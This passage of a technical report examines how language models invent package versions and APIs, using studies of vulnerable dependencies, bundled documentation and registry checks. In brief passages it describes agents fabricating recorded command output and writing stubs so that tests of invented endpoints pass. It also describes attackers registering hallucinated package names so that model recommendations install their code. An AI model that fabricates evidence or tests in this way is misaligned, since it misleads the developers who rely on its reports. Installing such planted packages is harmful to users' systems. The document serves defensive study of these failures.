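In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used several of these checks on ten models from 2025 and early 2026. They gave the models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and told them to write a version number next to each package they imported. The models included one for 27% to 95% of their imports, depending on the model. The researchers looked up these versions on PyPI and found no matching release for about 11% of all imports. Most of the unmatched numbers looked like normal version numbers. Several models gave version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, an image-processing package, but its releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. The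 underlying OpenCV software has a version 4.8.0, so a web page could seem to confirm the number even though PyPI has no such release of the package.

A version number that matches the registry may still be a guess. Six models gave NumPy 2.2.5, released in April 2025, although their training data supposedly ended between April 2024 and January 2025. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models guessed the next number and happened to be right. But for most of these models, they had to rely on the model's own answer about its training cutoff, so some training data may have included the release.

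A version can also exist but fail to install. Python 3.12 removed the `distutils` module, which many older packages need during installation. On another set of problems, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs installed and satisfied the type checker under Python 3.10, but 34% did under Python 3.12. An agent should therefore check a version in the project's environment.

The type checker only roughly predicted whether a program would work. Of the 560 GPT-5.4 programs that installed and satisfied the type checker, 52% passed their tests, compared with 36% of the 164 that did not. Many of the failures had nothing to do with the package. Of the programs that failed, 57% ran but gave a wrong result. An agent that uses a failed test as evidence about an API has to read the error message, because only some errors mean that a function is missing.

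### Checking the NumPy example

Suppose a research agent reports that NumPy 2.0.0 removed `np.compare_chararrays`. The last release before that was 1.26.4. The agent can install the two versions in separate environments, both with Python 3.12, and run the same lines in each. `hasattr` tests whether a name exists. Going by NumPy's documentation, the results should be:

| Check | NumPy 1.26.4 | NumPy 2.0.0 |
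|---|---|---|
| `hasattr(np, "compare_chararrays")` | True | False |
| `hasattr(np.char, "compare_chararrays")` | True | True |
| The manual's example, using `np.char.compare_chararrays` | False, true, false | False, true, false |

These results would confirm the package, the symbol, the version and the kind of change, since the name is gone from one namespace but the function still works in another. They would also correct the agent that said the removal happened in 2.5.0, because the short name is already missing in 2.0.0. Running `hasattr(np.strings, "compare_chararrays")` would also rule out the wrong replacement. The agent would still need the documentation to find out which replacement NumPy recommends for new code.

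Running the software can also show whether the parameter names really changed, which the two manual pages left open. The agent calls `np.char.compare_chararrays` in version 1.26.4 with the names from the newer manual, `a1`, `a2` and `cmp`. If the call works, version 2.0 did not introduce those names, and the older manual was probably wrong. Python's built-in `help` command is a poor substitute for this test because it displays the same text that NumPy uses to generate its manual.

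If the agent doesn't know roughly when a function disappeared, it can test a release in the middle of the range and then keep halving the range. Seven tests are enough for 100 releases if the developers removed the function only once. The agent can also use `git log -S` to search the project's history for the edit that removed the name, and `git tag --contains` to list the releases that include that edit.

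An acceptance check can use this kind of evidence without asking a model to judge whether a page supports a claim. A program reruns the recorded command and compares the new output with the recorded output. It has to rerun the command because the agent could have invented the recorded output, just as it could invent a quotation.

### How much live version data helps

Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* extends the company's earlier test of GPT-5 to seven models released between February 2025 and February 2026. Without live data, each model recommended a version to use for each of about 37,000 package versions, making about 258,000 recommendations in total. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 recommended a version that didn't exist about one time in four, while the best of the newer models did so about one time in 16.

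The newer models also advised developers to stay on their current version about 33% of the time, up from about 17%. A model can't invent a version when it recommends the one already in use. Among answers that recommended an upgrade, the rate of invented versions still fell from roughly 30% to 9%. Part of that drop may be because the newer models recommended no change for the packages where they were most likely to invent a version.

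Recommendations to keep the current version were usually harmless, because 93% to 95% of them were for versions without known vulnerabilities. But the most cautious models left 800 to 900 serious vulnerabilities in place. Some of these count as missed changes, because the developers had released a fix that was not in the model's knowledge.

Sonatype then gave a small, cheap model, GPT-5 Nano, access to Sonatype Guide, the live-data tool Sonatype sells. This test used only 397 package versions. Sonatype chose them because models had already invented versions for them, or because they had serious vulnerabilities or unusual version numbers.

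| Model | Invented versions (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, no live data | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no live data | 35.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no live data | 32.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano with Sonatype Guide | 6.8 |

The 6.8% can't be compared with the one in 16 from the main study, because these cases were much harder. GPT-5 Nano had already got about 220 of them wrong, so its 88.9% partly reflects how Sonatype chose them. Sonatype did not report how the larger models would do with the same tool.

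Even with access to live data, GPT-5 Nano gave about 27 versions that do not exist. The model could choose whether to call the tool that supplied the data, and it wrote the final version number itself. A program that looked up each final answer in the registry would have caught all of these errors, although public registries, unlike Guide, don't rank upgrades by risk.

### Documentation inside the package

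An installed package can include its own documentation. Since version 16.2, Next.js has put its full documentation in a folder inside the package. Next.js' *[AI] Ship bundled docs in next and generate AGENTS.md in create-next-app* explains that agents working from old training data produced "hallucinated APIs and deprecated patterns". Upgrading Next.js also updates the documentation, so Next.js can point agents to pages that match the installed version.

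Using the installed package as the source avoids several of the problems with web search. The agent can't pick up a page about another version, no search tool shortens the text, and an outsider can't plant a false page without altering the package. Next.js has since withdrawn the separate skills and search tools that gave agents the same information.

Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reports a March 2026 run of 12 combinations of model and coding tool on 21 tasks. The average pass rate was 64% without the documentation and 88% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 went from passing 15 tasks to passing all 21, and Kimi K2.5 from 4 to 11. MiniMax M2.7 improved only from 11 to 13, so access to the documentation did not make up for a weaker model.

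The gain may be somewhat smaller than it looks. A note under the results describes the second figure as "additional evals that passed" with the documentation. If Next.js added these to the tasks an agent had already passed, the score could not go down, and the agent might have solved some of the added tasks on a second attempt even without the documentation.

In Vercel's earlier test, agents with documentation had a 100% pass rate, compared with 53% for agents without it. The documentation was a copy downloaded into the project and not yet part of the package. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but its percentages are consistent with 19, so one task would change the result by about five points. Both sets of results come from the software's makers.

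Documentation in the package covers the installed version, so it is less useful for planning an upgrade. For example, the files included with Next.js 16.2 don't tell an agent what changes in 16.3. A separate command, `next upgrade --agent`, collects the migration guides for the new version and passes them to a coding agent.

### Does running the code expose every invention?

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) argues that developers worry too much about invented functions. As soon as someone runs the code, the call fails and the error message identifies it. The developer can fix the call or give the message back to the model, and tools such as Claude Code do this automatically. Ordinary text can't be tested this way, so a reader has to suspect a false statement enough to look it up.

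The argument holds for a call to `np.compare_chararrays` in version 2.0. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues agree in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) that a test based on the real software would catch an invented function at once. Willison limits his claim to inventions of this kind. He warns that code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, and he advises developers to try it themselves even if it has passed automated tests.

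Some false claims about a software version never cause an error, such as a false claim about how NumPy 2.0 changed `float32` calculations. A developer could find the change by running the same calculation in the old and new versions and comparing the results, but would first need a reason to suspect that calculation.

Running the code also reveals little about future changes. Python hides many deprecation warnings by default, and even with every warning switched on, the installed package can only warn about changes planned before its release. If a model reports that NumPy will remove a function next year, the absence of a warning doesn't prove the model wrong, so the programmer has to look for the announcement.

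Hosted services are harder to test than packages. The package a developer installs for a hosted service usually only sends requests to it, and the company can change the service at any time, so a function may still exist in the package after the service has stopped accepting its requests. The developer also can't install last year's version of the service to compare it with the current one. A real request can still answer some questions. When Bugbot flagged `claude-sonnet-4-20250514` as an invalid model name, a single request to Anthropic would have shown that it worked.

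Many tests, however, never contact the service. They use a stub, a small stand-in that returns prepared answers. Krentsel and colleagues mention a stub that ignores the service's limit on how many requests a program may send. A test can also pass when an agent invents an endpoint and then writes a stub for it, even though the real service has no such endpoint. A second agent reviewing the code may not catch the error if it sees only the same files.

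Much of the advice that models give is never run as code, such as "stay on 2.4 until you have replaced these calls" or a review comment that iOS 26 does not exist. To test such advice, someone has to turn it into a question they can answer by running the software, such as whether the calls work in version 2.5. The developers who most need to do this may see no reason to, because they believe the advice.

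### A real package can still be dangerous

Installing a package with an invented name normally fails, but it works once someone registers the name on PyPI, which anyone can do. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Willison, 2024) describes a test by Bar Lanyado, who asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented packages they recommended repeatedly. In January 2024, Lanyado registered a harmless package under one of those names, `huggingface-cli`, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in the next three months.

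The number of people who followed a model's advice was probably lower, since automated systems also download packages from PyPI. But an attacker could have used the same name to distribute harmful code. The package would have passed a registry look-up, and installing it successfully would have seemed to confirm that the model was right. Krentsel and colleagues report that attackers now register such names in advance.

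Before installing an unfamiliar package, the agent should check that the project's own website or documentation gives the same package name. Installing a package can run its code, so the agent should install it in an isolated environment without access to passwords or other projects. A separate Python environment like the one in the NumPy example keeps versions apart but does not protect the rest of the computer.

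Real packages from trustworthy developers can have security flaws too. Wang, Wu and colleagues checked the package versions in the models' answers against a public database of known vulnerabilities. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the answers included at least one vulnerable version. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. Across the models, 72% to 91% of the flaws were public before the model's training cutoff.

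The researchers chose only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability, which raises these rates. When a model gave no version, they filled in the latest release as of February 2026, which probably explains why the most common vulnerable version, Django 6.0.1, is newer than nine of the ten models' cutoffs. The substitution has little effect on the results for the five models that gave a version for at least 88% of their imports, and between 46% and 52% of those models' answers still included a vulnerable version.

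Avoiding a vulnerable version can bring back the problem of API changes. For 95% of the vulnerable versions, every release with the same major number had at least one known flaw. To avoid known flaws, a developer would then have to move to a different major release, where functions are more likely to have changed.

Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped. The share of answers with a vulnerable version fell by at most 2.2 points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose by 4.3. When Wang, Wu and colleagues looked up the safest version of each package and put it in the prompt, the share fell to 10.9–27.6%. Supplying the versions also helped programs run on a separate set of problems. The pass rates of nine models rose from 6–18% to 32–52%, although GPT-5.4's fell by two points from 49%.

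The researchers also tried adding descriptions of functions from the installed packages. Compared with supplying the versions alone, the effect on pass rates ranged from a four-point loss to a two-point gain. They suspect that the search often selected descriptions of functions the program did not need. Some of the remaining vulnerabilities were unavoidable because no clean release existed. Others came from packages the models added themselves, for which the prompt contained no safe version.
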